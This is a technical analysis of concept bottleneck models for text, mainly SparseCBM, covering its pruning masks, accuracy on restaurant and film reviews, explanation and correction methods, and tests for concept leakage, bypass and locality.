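H ≈ ζI + (1/m) Σ ∇L(i)∇L(i)ᵀ, summed over m gradients.

Each ∇L(i) is the gradient of the loss on one sample of the training data, I is the identity matrix, and ζ is a small constant that keeps the result invertible. The calculation needs only gradients, which training software already computes. A weight gets a large diagonal entry if small changes to it strongly affect the loss on many samples.

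This matrix is as large as the Hessian, so Kurtic and colleagues keep only blocks of 50 by 50 entries along its diagonal and treat the rest as zero. That leaves about 4 billion entries for BERT, which fit on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They use 1,024 gradients and update the inverse after each one, which avoids an inversion at the end that would be slow and prone to numerical error.

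The scores also ignore most dependencies between weights. There are too many possible sets of several million weights to compare them all, so the method scores each weight or block separately and removes all the lowest scorers together. Two weights that do the same job may therefore both score low, even though the network needs one of them. Kurtic and colleagues acknowledge that others had examined these approximations closely only for image networks, and offer their accuracy results as indirect evidence that the approximations work for BERT.

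On a question-answering test called SQuAD, BERT scored 88.5 out of 100 before pruning and 88.3 after losing 90 per cent of its encoder weights. The pruned model's remaining weights were adjusted over 30 passes through the training data, and it also learned to imitate the full model's outputs.

### How large each subnetwork may be

By default, each mask in SparseCBM must remove at least a fraction 1 − 1/K of the weights, where K is the number of concepts. Both datasets that Tan and colleagues used have four concepts, so each subnetwork keeps at most a quarter of the backbone's weights. They wanted the concepts to use separate weights, and four subnetworks of that size can just fit in the backbone without overlapping.

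The rule makes separation possible without enforcing it. If the four masks each picked a quarter of the weights at random, any two of them would share about 6 per cent of all the weights, and about 32 per cent of the weights would belong to no mask. Tan and colleagues do find overlaps between the subnetworks, which they attribute to the lack of any constraint that would keep them apart. They also observe that different concepts need different proportions of the network. (Whether another mask could have served a concept equally well is a separate question.)

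Removing three quarters of the weights is also mild pruning compared with what BERT can lose on SQuAD. The remaining quarter of its encoder contains about 21 million weights. Many of them could be unnecessary for the concept and remain only because the limit allows them.

### The data

CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews with ratings from one to five stars. Tan and colleagues trained on 1,755 reviews, used 1,673 for development, and tested on 1,685. People labelled each review as positive, negative or unknown for Food, Ambiance, Service and Noise. The proportion marked unknown ranges from 26 per cent for Food to 78 per cent for Noise. A concept predictor has to beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common label for each concept, which is about 58 per cent.

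IMDB-C contains film reviews with a positive or negative label, and its concepts are Acting, Storyline, Emotion and Cinematography. It has only 100 reviews for training, 50 for development and 50 for testing. The same guessing strategy would get about 44 per cent of its concept values right.

The backbones were three models of the BERT family (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) and three sizes of OPT, a family of open text-generating models, with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. For each backbone, Tan and colleagues compared SparseCBM with two alternatives. The standard model predicts the label directly, without concepts. The dense CBM is a bottleneck model without masks. Each score averages three runs.

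### Accuracy on restaurant reviews

The table gives the accuracy on CEBaB in per cent.

| Backbone | Concepts, dense CBM | Concepts, SparseCBM | Label, standard | Label, dense CBM | Label, SparseCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.1 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| BERT | 83.2 | 83.5 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa | 82.6 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| OPT-125M | 85.4 | 86.2 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
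| OPT-350M | 87.8 | 87.3 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.0 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

Most of the loss in label accuracy comes from the bottleneck rather than the masks. With DistilBERT, adding concepts lowers accuracy by 6.4 points, and adding masks recovers 0.8 of them. On average over the six backbones, SparseCBM is 2.4 points below the standard model and 0.1 below the dense CBM. OPT-350M is the exception, since adding masks lowers its accuracy by a further 1.7 points.

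The results support Tan and colleagues' claim that SparseCBM can match ordinary bottleneck models, but not their stronger claim, made in places, that it outperforms them. With 1,685 test reviews and an accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error of a single score is about 1.1 points, and most of the differences between the dense and sparse models are smaller than that. Comparing the models review by review would detect smaller differences, but the paper reports only averages, without the spread between runs.

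Matching is still a useful result, because each concept's subnetwork leaves out at least three quarters of the backbone and the predictions are hardly worse. But the comparison cannot show whether the concepts needed different subnetworks. Testing that would also require pruning the backbone once, giving all four concepts the same mask, and checking whether the accuracy fell. Tan and colleagues did not include such a model.

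The dense CBM's concept score of 82.6 per cent is also surprisingly far below the 96.1 per cent that Tan, Yuan and colleagues had reported for RoBERTa with a bottleneck on restaurant reviews. The two papers report similar label accuracies, and the later one does not comment on the gap in concept scores.

### Accuracy on film reviews

On IMDB-C the pattern is similar.

| Backbone | Concepts, dense CBM | Concepts, SparseCBM | Label, standard | Label, dense CBM | Label, SparseCBM |
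|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67.5 | 68.4 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| BERT | 68.2 | 69.8 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| RoBERTa | 69.9 | 70.2 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| OPT-125M | 68.7 | 70.0 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| OPT-350M | 72.6 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 76.8 | 76.4 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 86.6 |

The test set has only 50 reviews, so these numbers are weak evidence about small differences. One review is worth 2 points, and the sampling error at 80 per cent accuracy is almost 6 points. It is also unclear how Tan and colleagues calculated the numbers. SparseCBM scores 76.9 per cent with DistilBERT, but a single run on 50 reviews can only score a multiple of 2 per cent, and an average of three such runs can be 76.7 or 77.3 but not 76.9. Averaging over batches of unequal size could explain the figure, but the paper gives no explanation.

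Tan and colleagues also asked GPT-4, then widely regarded as the most capable language model, to label the texts without any training on the two datasets. On CEBaB, it got 51.3 per cent of the ratings and 75.9 per cent of the concepts right, below every trained model in the table. The comparison shows the value of training on these labels in 2023, but it doesn't indicate what current models could do.

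### Sparsity and model size

Tan and colleagues also varied the proportion of weights that the masks remove. On CEBaB, larger backbones tolerated more pruning before their accuracy fell, but excessive pruning harmed all of them. They attribute the larger models' tolerance to greater redundancy. The paper plots these results but gives no numerical thresholds in the text.

Kurtic and colleagues measured a similar effect on SQuAD, using the full 12-layer BERT and versions cut down to 6 and 3 layers. Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered the 12-layer model's score by 1.2 points, the 6-layer model's by 1.5 and the 3-layer model's by 2.2. Each model had one task and one mask, so the figures support the general trend but not any particular setting for SparseCBM.

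The trend helps the method, because the sparsity rule becomes stricter as the number of concepts grows. With four concepts, each mask removes at least 75 per cent of the weights, and with 20 it removes at least 95 per cent. Small backbones may therefore limit how many concepts a designer can use. More concepts also increase training time, since each needs its own round of pruning. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that concepts could share part of their masks to reduce it, but sharing would give up some of the separation the masks are meant to provide.

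### A later run

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, compared SparseCBM with their own method, which finds concepts without human labels. They used RoBERTa and three datasets. On beer reviews, SparseCBM and the dense CBM both reached 88.3 per cent label accuracy, and RoBERTa alone reached 88.2. On hotel reviews the three were again almost equal, with SparseCBM and RoBERTa alone at 98.1 per cent and the dense CBM at 97.9.

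SparseCBM did less well on CEBaB, where it got 64.4 per cent of the ratings right, against 66.9 for the dense CBM and 68.2 for RoBERTa alone. The masks lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, whereas Tan and colleagues had found a gain of 0.2 points with the same backbone. The number of concepts may have contributed to this drop. Sun and colleagues state that they set it to 20 for all concept-based methods, although CEBaB has annotations for only four. If that setting applied to SparseCBM, its masks would have removed at least 95 per cent of the weights.

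Sun and colleagues repeat only SparseCBM's label predictions and do not report its concept accuracy or examine its subnetworks. Other repetitions may exist, but this one again used a small backbone, so it does not show how the method behaves above 1.3 billion weights.

### Whether the subnetworks share their weights

The prediction formula multiplies each mask by the same trained weights, θ*, so a weight that belongs to both the Food and the Service subnetworks would have the same value in each. But the pruning solution also changes the surviving weights to compensate for those it sets to zero, and the changes depend on the concept.

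If the weights 1.0 and 0.5 from the earlier example interact, two concepts can have the same mask but require different values for the weight they share. For Food, both curvatures are 2 and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 1. Removing the second weight increases the loss less than removing the first, so the method removes the second, and the formula for Δ raises the first from 1.0 to 1.25. For Service, the off-diagonal entry is −1 and everything else is the same. The method again removes the second weight, which gives the same mask, (1, 0), but it lowers the first weight from 1.0 to 0.75.

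If SparseCBM keeps the first weight at 1.0 for both concepts, removing the second weight raises the loss by 0.25 in each case, but the score gives 0.19. This error can also change which weight is pruned. Suppose that three weights all equal 1. The first two have curvature 1 and an interaction of 0.9, so either can largely stand in for the other. The third has curvature 0.5 and no interactions. Removing the first raises the loss by about 0.1 if the second can adjust and by 0.5 if it cannot. Removing the third raises it by 0.25 either way. Pruning by score would therefore remove the first weight, although removing the third would raise the loss less when the remaining weights stay fixed.

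The paper contains evidence for both versions. In the appendix, Tan and colleagues give the update to the surviving weights along with the importance score. But their procedure for correcting a wrong concept freezes the backbone and changes only the masks. It can switch a removed weight back on, which makes most sense if all the concepts share one set of stored weights.

Most of this evidence would fit a version of the method that uses the scores only to choose the masks, then trains a single set of weights with all the masks in place. Tan and colleagues write that one backward pass of the split loss can optimise the masked model. Some training after masking seems likely, because masking alone tends to reduce accuracy. When Kurtic and colleagues removed half of BERT's weights in one step, its SQuAD score fell from 88.5 to 83.2 even with the compensating update, and one further pass of training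 restored it. This is only indirect evidence about SparseCBM, since a restaurant rating may be easier to preserve than the answer to a question. Which version produced the reported accuracies is unclear from the paper's equations and description, and would have to be checked in the code that Tan and colleagues released.

Whether the concepts share weights affects what an overlap between two subnetworks means. If they do, Food and Service are parts of one network, and changing a weight that both masks keep can affect both concepts. If the weights are updated separately for each concept, SparseCBM consists of four sparse networks that started from the same backbone. An overlap then means only that two networks have a nonzero weight in the same position, and changing that weight in Food's network would not affect Service.

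## Reading and correcting SparseCBM's path for one text

Tan and colleagues explain a trained SparseCBM's prediction using each concept's contribution to the label, the mask that defines the concept's subnetwork, and a score for each token's influence on the concept. They present these as one pathway from tokens to label.

### Concept contributions

For every text, SparseCBM's score for a label is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, each of which is the concept's activation times its weight for that label. With five possible star ratings, each concept makes five contributions, one to each rating's score.

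The sigmoid makes these numbers harder to read than those of the four-word review, where a rude waiter could make Service negative. Activations lie between 0 and 1, so the sign of a concept's contribution depends only on its label weight and is the same for every text. If the small network passed its concept scores through a sigmoid, Food's 2.0 would become 0.88 and Service's −2.0 would become 0.12. With label weights of 1 and 0.5, their contributions would be 0.88 and 0.06, so Service would count slightly in the restaurant's favour.

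An empty review would give both concepts an activation of 0.5 and a label score of 0.75. Measured from there, Food contributes 0.38 and Service −0.19, which makes more sense. The formula measures from an activation of zero instead, which no text produces. (A model with a separate activation for "negative Service" could give it a negative weight and avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues allow concepts with several values, but they write the formula for one activation per concept.)

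### Masks

Tan and colleagues draw each concept's mask as a heatmap of kept and removed weights. The heatmap shows which weights can affect the concept. But training fixes the mask, so the heatmap is the same for every text and doesn't by itself explain the prediction for one text. In the small network, the Service mask includes h3 even for the review "pasta superb", where h3 is 0 and contributes nothing. An explanation of one prediction also has to report how strongly the kept parts responded to that text.

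The masks select weights rather than neurons, although Tan and colleagues describe this read-out as identifying the neurons responsible for a concept. A neuron has many weights, so if the Food mask keeps half of them and the Service mask keeps the other half, both concepts use the neuron even though their masks do not overlap.

### Token scores

SparseCBM's token scores come from a gradient method. The gradient contains one slope of the concept's output for each number that represents the token, and the token's score is the length of that gradient. Because the calculation runs through the concept's masked network, each token gets one score for Food and another for Service. (Tan and colleagues call this the gradient of the mask with respect to the token. The mask does not vary with the text, so they presumably mean the gradient of the concept's output or of its loss.)

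In the small network each token is a single number, so the length of the gradient is its absolute value. In terms of the tokens, Service = 0.5 superb − 0.5 waiter − 2 rude. Ignoring the sigmoid, the scores are as follows.

| Token | Actual contribution to Service | Token score for Service |
|---|---|---|
| pasta | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| waiter | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| rude | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | −2.0 | 3.0 |

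"Superb" and "waiter" get equal scores although they push Service in opposite directions, and the scores do not sum to the concept's value. Including the sigmoid multiplies every score by the sigmoid's slope at −2.0, which is about 0.1. The sum falls to 0.31, which still doesn't match the activation of 0.12.

The slope is also a problem because it is small whenever the concept score is far from zero. At a concept score of 5 it is about 0.007, a sixteenth of its value at −2.0. A word that moves a concept score far from zero may therefore get a lower token score than a word that slightly changes a concept score near zero. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within one review for one concept, but it does affect comparisons of token scores between concepts or between reviews.

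### A film review from tokens to label

One of Tan and colleagues' examples is a review of a remake of a 1963 film. The reviewer thinks nobody should have remade the original and finds the remake less frightening, but says twice that the remake is not a bad film in itself. On the acting, the reviewer calls Liam Neeson excellent and says most of the cast holds up, except for Owen Wilson, who "did not bring the right feel" to his character.

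SparseCBM, here with OPT-350M as its backbone, runs the review through its subnetworks for Acting, Storyline, Emotion and Cinematography, and adds up their contributions to classify the review as positive or negative. It wrongly rated the acting as negative.

To find out why, a user would look at the token scores for Acting. The clause about Owen Wilson is a likely cause, but "excellent" and "exception" could both have high scores. Because the scores have no signs, the user cannot tell whether the model gave the complaint too much weight or misread the praise. The Acting mask cannot show which happened either, since the model uses the same mask for reviews whose acting it rates correctly.

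*Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on automatic correction, lists the human labels for the same review as positive for Acting, negative for Emotion and Cinematography, unknown for Storyline, and positive for the review as a whole. The Storyline label is surprising because the reviewer's main complaint is that the film strayed too far from Shirley Jackson's story. A model that rated Storyline as negative because of this complaint would be marked wrong, and a correction based on the label would train it to ignore the complaint.

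### Agreement between the levels

The link from concepts to label is additively and interventionally consistent by construction. If Acting's activation rises by 0.2, the label score changes by exactly 0.2 times Acting's weight. The link from masks to concepts supports only the prediction that changing a weight outside the Acting mask leaves Acting's activation unchanged. The mask doesn't show what changing a weight inside it would do.

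The link from tokens to concepts is the weakest, because unsigned token scores don't show whether deleting a word will raise or lower the concept score. In a nonlinear network, the size of the effect may also be wrong, because a gradient measures the effect of small changes and deleting a word is a large change. Some signed methods produce token scores that sum to the concept score, and SparseCBM could use one without changing the model.

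The token scores are more useful for checking semantic consistency. A user who sees a score of 0.5 for "superb" under Service can tell that the concept depends on a word about the food.

Tan and colleagues claim that the three levels create "a synergy that surpasses the mere aggregation of these elements". They support this with accuracy tables and illustrated examples, but report no measure of agreement between the levels. For instance, they could have checked whether deleting the highest-scoring tokens for Acting changed its activation more than deleting random tokens did. High accuracy doesn't establish agreement, since a model may predict a concept well while its token scores highlight the wrong words.

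### Which model the path explains

Tan and colleagues set out to interpret the predictions of fine-tuned language models, but all three read-outs describe SparseCBM's pruned networks. The read-outs therefore suit someone who uses SparseCBM as the classifier, but not someone who wants to understand the decisions of an existing dense model.

The two models can also reach different decisions. With DistilBERT on CEBaB, SparseCBM's label accuracy was 5.6 points below the standard model's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 5.6% of the test set, or about 94 reviews. They probably disagreed on many more, because two models with similar accuracy can make their mistakes on different texts. Even where they agree, they may have reached the same rating in different ways. Tan and colleagues do not report how often the two models agree.

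### Correcting a concept by changing its mask

SparseCBM also has a procedure for correcting a mispredicted concept. It freezes all the weights and changes only that concept's mask. First, the procedure computes a gradient for the subnetwork on the misread text, which gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight. It then gives each weight a saliency score, which is the size of the slope times the weight:

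S = |gradient × weight|.

A weight's saliency estimates how much the error would change if the procedure switched that weight on or off. Finally, the procedure drops the kept weights with the lowest saliency and restores the same number of removed weights with the highest. This number is a fraction r of all the weights in the backbone. If r is 1 per cent, the procedure drops 1 per cent of the backbone's weights and restores another 1 per cent, which replaces 4 per cent of a subnetwork that keeps a quarter of the weights.

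Like the token score, saliency has no sign. Suppose restoring one weight would lower the error by 0.6 and restoring another would raise it by 0.9. The second has the higher saliency, so the procedure would restore it first and increase the error. The rule comes from methods for training sparse networks, in which a restored weight typically starts at zero and training moves it in whichever direction lowers the error. In SparseCBM, the restored weight returns at its old value and stays there. Tan and colleagues say the joint loss further optimises the mask, which may undo bad choices, but they do not describe this step in detail.

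The correction affects only one concept, which is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Because the weights are frozen and Storyline has its own mask, changing the Acting mask cannot alter the Storyline activation. In a bottleneck model with one shared backbone, retraining the backbone to fix Acting could affect every concept.

### The results on CEBaB and the Acting case

Tan and colleagues tested the correction on CEBaB with DistilBERT. It improved both concept and label predictions, and the best value of r was 1 per cent. Their chart shows the gains alongside the scores of ordinary DistilBERT models trained separately on the concepts or the label. They treat these scores as a theoretical upper bound, which limits the correction's possible gain on labels to 5.6 points. They state that the findings also hold for other language models, but the experiment uses only DistilBERT.

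In the film review, the correction changed Acting from negative to positive, which Tan and colleagues say also refined the final label. They compare the Acting masks before and after, and interpret the difference as revealing the mechanism behind the mistake. However, the second mask is the model's mask "after seeing all test samples". SparseCBM with OPT-350M got 73.3 per cent of the film concepts right, so if Acting was typical, the model misjudged it in about 13 of the 50 test reviews. The difference would then combine the effects of about 13 corrections, and nobody could attribute it to this review alone.

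This detail also affects how much the accuracy gains show. The procedure uses the test set to find which concepts are wrong, then permanently changes the masks to correct them. Tan and colleagues do not specify whether they scored each review before or after correcting it. If they scored it afterwards, part of the improvement comes from giving the model the answers. If they scored it first, the gains are much stronger evidence, because they show that the model learned something useful for later reviews. The separately trained DistilBERT is also not a true upper bound, because a model that learns from the test answers could exceed it.

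The figure of 2 per cent can describe the whole experiment only if successive corrections mostly swapped the same weights. DistilBERT's concept accuracy of 82.0 per cent implies about 300 errors per concept on the 1,685 test reviews. If the procedure replaced a different 1 per cent of the weights each time, the final mask would be very different from the original.

### Overwriting the concept by hand

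With SparseCBM, a person can also make the simpler correction that Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models allow, which is to overwrite the concept's value. Raising Acting's activation from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the label score by exactly 0.8 times Acting's weight and would not affect any other text.

Hand correction depends on the label being predicted from the concepts alone, as it is in SparseCBM. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reviews recent work and reports significant degradation, in tests with noisy inputs, among models that let information about the input bypass the concepts.

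Tan and colleagues object that overwriting a value does not repair the backbone, so the model will repeat the mistake on the same text. The objection is correct but limited, because a user who has corrected a review can store the corrected answer. Changing the mask would be more valuable if it prevented similar mistakes on other reviews, and testing that would require correcting one set of texts and measuring accuracy on another.

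Correcting the mask also requires knowing which concept is wrong, and the right value is needed to calculate the error. Anyone with this information could overwrite the activation by hand, which would certainly make the concept right, whereas adjusting the mask may leave it wrong. Hand correction is therefore at least as good for the current text. Adjusting the mask might work better on later texts, but it might also make previously correct predictions wrong. It also changes the explanations, so one given for an earlier review would no longer describe the current model.

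Both methods depend on people supplying accurate values. Tan, Peng and colleagues tested hand correction on bottleneck models built on T5, another language model. They reported macro F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give rare and common classes equal weight. With human concept labels, correction raised the label score on CEBaB from 80.63 to 81.05. With noisier concept labels from GPT-4, it lowered the score from 77.22 to 76.87. Correction with human labels raised the concept score only from 87.96 to 90.21. Overwriting every wrong concept would have brought it to 100, so the experiment must have corrected only some of them.

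### Correction without labels

CLEAR, a method that Tan, Peng and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025, is designed so that no one has to find the error. It replaces the masks with a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each input. Each concept has its own routing, so the subnetwork for Acting can differ from one review to the next, unlike a SparseCBM mask. The chosen experts form part of the explanation for that review.

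CLEAR looks for errors by measuring uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when probabilities are spread more evenly. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for the three values of a concept give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. CLEAR computes entropy for the concept prediction and for the router's choice of experts, and a clustering algorithm divides the results into confident and uncertain groups. When both the prediction and the choice of experts are uncertain, CLEAR flags the concept and runs more experts for it, without changing any weights. The number of experts rises gradually during the second half of training so that the model learns to use the additional ones.

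In one example, a restaurant review mentions hip hop playing but gives no opinion about noise. The model first rated Noise as positive and predicted five stars. With more experts, it changed Noise to unknown and the rating to four stars, both of which were correct.

The following macro F1 scores are for CLEAR with T5.

| Extra experts used | CEBaB concepts | CEBaB label | IMDB-C concepts | IMDB-C label |
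|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.63 | 81.30 | 69.65 | 80.63 |
| For every text | 86.62 | 78.81 | 65.74 | 78.55 |
| When CLEAR flags an error | 91.25 | 81.80 | 71.67 | 80.95 |
| When human labels show an error | 91.98 | 82.06 | 72.64 | 81.36 |

On CEBaB, automatic flags achieved about 70 per cent of the gain in concept score that human labels did. Using extra experts for every text made the results worse, so the flags matter. Even with perfect knowledge of the errors, extra experts closed less than a quarter of the gap between a concept score of 89.63 and 100. The automatic check misses errors that the model makes confidently, because entropy measures the model's uncertainty, not whether it is right. The gains in label score are small, and another table in the same paper gives automatic correction on CEBaB a label score of 82.14 instead of 81.80, which would put it ahead of correction with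 human labels.

Tan, Peng and colleagues do not include SparseCBM in their comparison, but they cite it among methods whose corrections experts usually have to design by hand. The two papers' scores are also hard to compare. For an ordinary bottleneck model with OPT-350M on CEBaB, the SparseCBM paper reports a concept score of 89.4, while Tan, Peng and colleagues report 87.27 for what appears to be the same baseline. CLEAR with OPT scored 88.24 before correction and 90.46 after, so its advantage over an ordinary bottleneck depends on which baseline is right.

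CLEAR may also separate the concepts less completely than SparseCBM does. In the formula for a single layer, the model sums the outputs of all the concepts' experts and passes the total to the next layer. Storyline's experts there would then receive information from Acting's experts, so running more experts for Acting could also change Storyline. But the formula for the final prediction gives each concept its own network, as in SparseCBM, and the two formulas agree only if the model keeps the concepts separate in every layer.

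## Whether a concept score rests on the words it names

SparseCBM's token scores can show that "superb" affects Service, but not why that matters. In the four-word review's network, Service equals 0.5 superb − 0.5 waiter − 2 rude. Reviews that contain both "waiter" and "rude" all make the same complaint about the service, yet their Service score is −2.0 if they also contain "superb" and −2.5 if they don't. The Service score alone is therefore enough to tell whether these reviewers praised the food, and praise for the food makes a positive label more likely. This is leakage, meaning that a concept's activation carries information about the label beyond the concept itself.

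In a bypass, information reaches the label without passing through any concept, so the concept scores leave out part of the computation. This differs from leakage, where the scores can account for the whole computation but credit some of it to concepts whose names don't describe it. The small network has no bypass, but adding a term such as 0.5 h2 to its logit would create one. "Superb" would then raise the logit by another 0.5, and overwriting both concepts would not remove that 0.5. Some models include such a term on purpose and report its size.

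Leakage also differs from a failure of locality, which occurs when a concept score depends on input unrelated to the concept. Both occur when the Service score depends on "superb". But if Service also changed with the word "Tuesday", which isn't predictive of the label, locality would fail without leakage. Leakage can also occur through words that are about the concept. If reviewers who dislike the food write longer complaints about the waiter, a Service score that varies with the length of the complaint contains information about the food.

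### Why concept labels do not prevent it

Training on concept labels rewards a model for predicting the label correctly, whichever words it uses. Suppose that half of all reviews report good service, but 80 per cent of those containing "superb" do. In some of the reviews containing "superb", the words about service are too vague to help. For these reviews, a model that ignores "superb" can only give good service a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the word can predict 0.8, which lowers the loss to 0.50. When concepts are correlated, training therefore encourages the model to score one concept using words about another.

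Concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they name, because most bottleneck models use soft activations, which can take any value between 0 and 1. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", using only images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the two concept scores. The second network reached 69 per cent accuracy, although the true concept labels were always "no" and so could support only a guess, with 50 per cent accuracy.

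The first network was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher score than one that doesn't, and these differences reveal which digit it is. Even meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked information in this way, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

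Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of this information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on two datasets designed so that the concepts reveal nothing about the label. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding them lowered it to near 0.5, as expected for such concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random rounded concepts could capture more about the data than expected. Rounding also doesn't improve locality. In the small network, the review "pasta superb" has a Service score of 0.5, so counting every score above zero as positive would indicate good service, which the review never mentions.

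Training the concepts and the label together directly encourages leakage, because the label error also shapes the concept scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues used the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues' work, but gave each model only one of the ten clinical concepts. A predictor that received the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80 on the grading scale, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single concept score therefore carried nearly all the information about the grade that the model could extract.

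Margeloiu and colleagues also trained the concept part first and the label part afterwards. The errors then ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, which they describe as similar to those of the predictor with true values. The errors were lower than that predictor's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other. This small gap is what one would expect if soft scores leak even without joint training.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the label is positive if at least two are true, and jointly trained a bottleneck on only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The two concepts alone can't determine the label when one is true and the other false, which is the case for half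 of the positive and half of the negative examples. A quarter of all positive-negative pairs are therefore tied, so the AUC from these concepts can't exceed 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

SparseCBM uses soft activations and joint training. Its split loss goes further by scoring each concept on how well it predicts the star rating on its own, which a Service score can do better if it also reflects the food. Giving Service its own subnetwork doesn't prevent this, because the mask limits which weights the subnetwork uses, not which words it reads. One could test whether the score reflects more than service by predicting the star rating from the Service activation alone and comparing the result with a prediction from the human Service label.

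### Testing where the scores come from

The earliest checks were done by eye. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, for concepts in photographs of birds. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. The team did not score how well the maps overlapped with the named body parts, and they acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

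The same thing happened in models whose concept part had never been trained on the species labels, so joint training can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that every photograph of a species in the dataset has the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern. For example, a network that recognises a goldfinch by its beak can predict the wing pattern correctly without using that part of the image.

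Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, replaced inspection by eye with measurements. They define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features that is enough to predict it. Their first measure looks for the most damaging change outside that region. For concept j and input x, it is the largest value of

|g(x′)(j) − g(x)(j)|,

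where g(x)(j) is the predicted concept and x′ may be any input that matches x inside the region. They average this over the concepts. The search can produce inputs unlike anything the model would meet in use, so a second measure considers only real examples. It finds the example with the same true value of the concept whose predicted value differs most. However, such an example may also differ inside the region. Two reviews that both report bad service may use quite different words for it, and a model that reads only those words may be less certain about one of them. The second measure therefore mixes locality with ordinary prediction error.

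The third measure is the easiest to apply to text. It masks a concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compares the effects. In the four-word review, masking "waiter" and "rude" changes the Service score by 2.5, while masking "pasta" and "superb" changes it by 0.5. Masking "pasta" and "superb" changes the Food score by 2.0, while masking "waiter" and "rude" leaves it unchanged. On average, masking relevant words changes a concept's score by 2.25, and masking irrelevant words changes it by 0.25.

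Raman and colleagues conclude that many commonly used concept models do not satisfy locality, even on data without shortcuts, where the irrelevant features did not help predict the concept. They attribute this to concept predictors that do not clearly separate one concept from another. Such tests are simpler on images than on text, because a box around an object can mark its region.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, trained a concept model to detect toxic online comments, then replaced the identity group named in a comment with another. The toxicity score should barely change if toxicity depends on what a comment says about people rather than which group it names. The logit changed by 0.45 on average, and by about 1.1 or more in the most affected tenth of cases. The model predicts the label from the concept scores alone, so the group names must have affected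 those scores. A small correction, which rescaled the concepts without retraining the rest of the model, reduced the average change to 0.24 but also lowered the F1 score for toxicity, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.708 to 0.698.

### A bypass in a model of sheep pain

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026), a study of facial pain in sheep, shows that concept explanations can look convincing even when a bypass makes the concepts unnecessary. The study used 484 photographs and a clinical scale that describes the eyes, ears and nose. Its first model compared each part of the face with four phrases from the scale, such as "ears rotated backward". It combined the phrases into a vector, weighted by how well each one matched, and added this to a vector describing the part's appearance. The classifier received the sum, so information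 about appearance could bypass the phrases.

When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed a phrase and ran the model again, the logit changed by about 0.0001, although the logits ranged from about 1 to 10. The most influential phrase supported the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 cases. The usual signs had nevertheless suggested that the model was using the phrases. Its attention weights, which measure how strongly each part of the face was matched with each phrase, formed an orderly pattern. A learned gate, which could have blocked the phrases by falling to 0, averaged 0.41.

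The model could bypass the phrases because the appearance vector already contained enough information for the prediction, so training put no pressure on the model to use them. Each of the four phrases received a weight of about 0.25, so the phrase vector was almost the same for every photograph. The gate could stay open because adding a nearly constant vector did no harm.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed the bypass by building a bottleneck whose classifier received only eight concept scores, such as "ear flat" and "eye partly closed". The classifier had no other input, so they did not need another removal test to show that it depended on the concepts. Agreement with the true pain level, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), fell from 0.578 to 0.524, which is less than the variation between test runs.

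Removing the bypass did not guarantee that the concepts meant what their names implied. Training the bottleneck without concept labels left its kappa practically unchanged at 0.528 but reduced its concept accuracy from 80.1 to 10.9 per cent. The classifier still depended entirely on eight numbers whose names were nearly always wrong.

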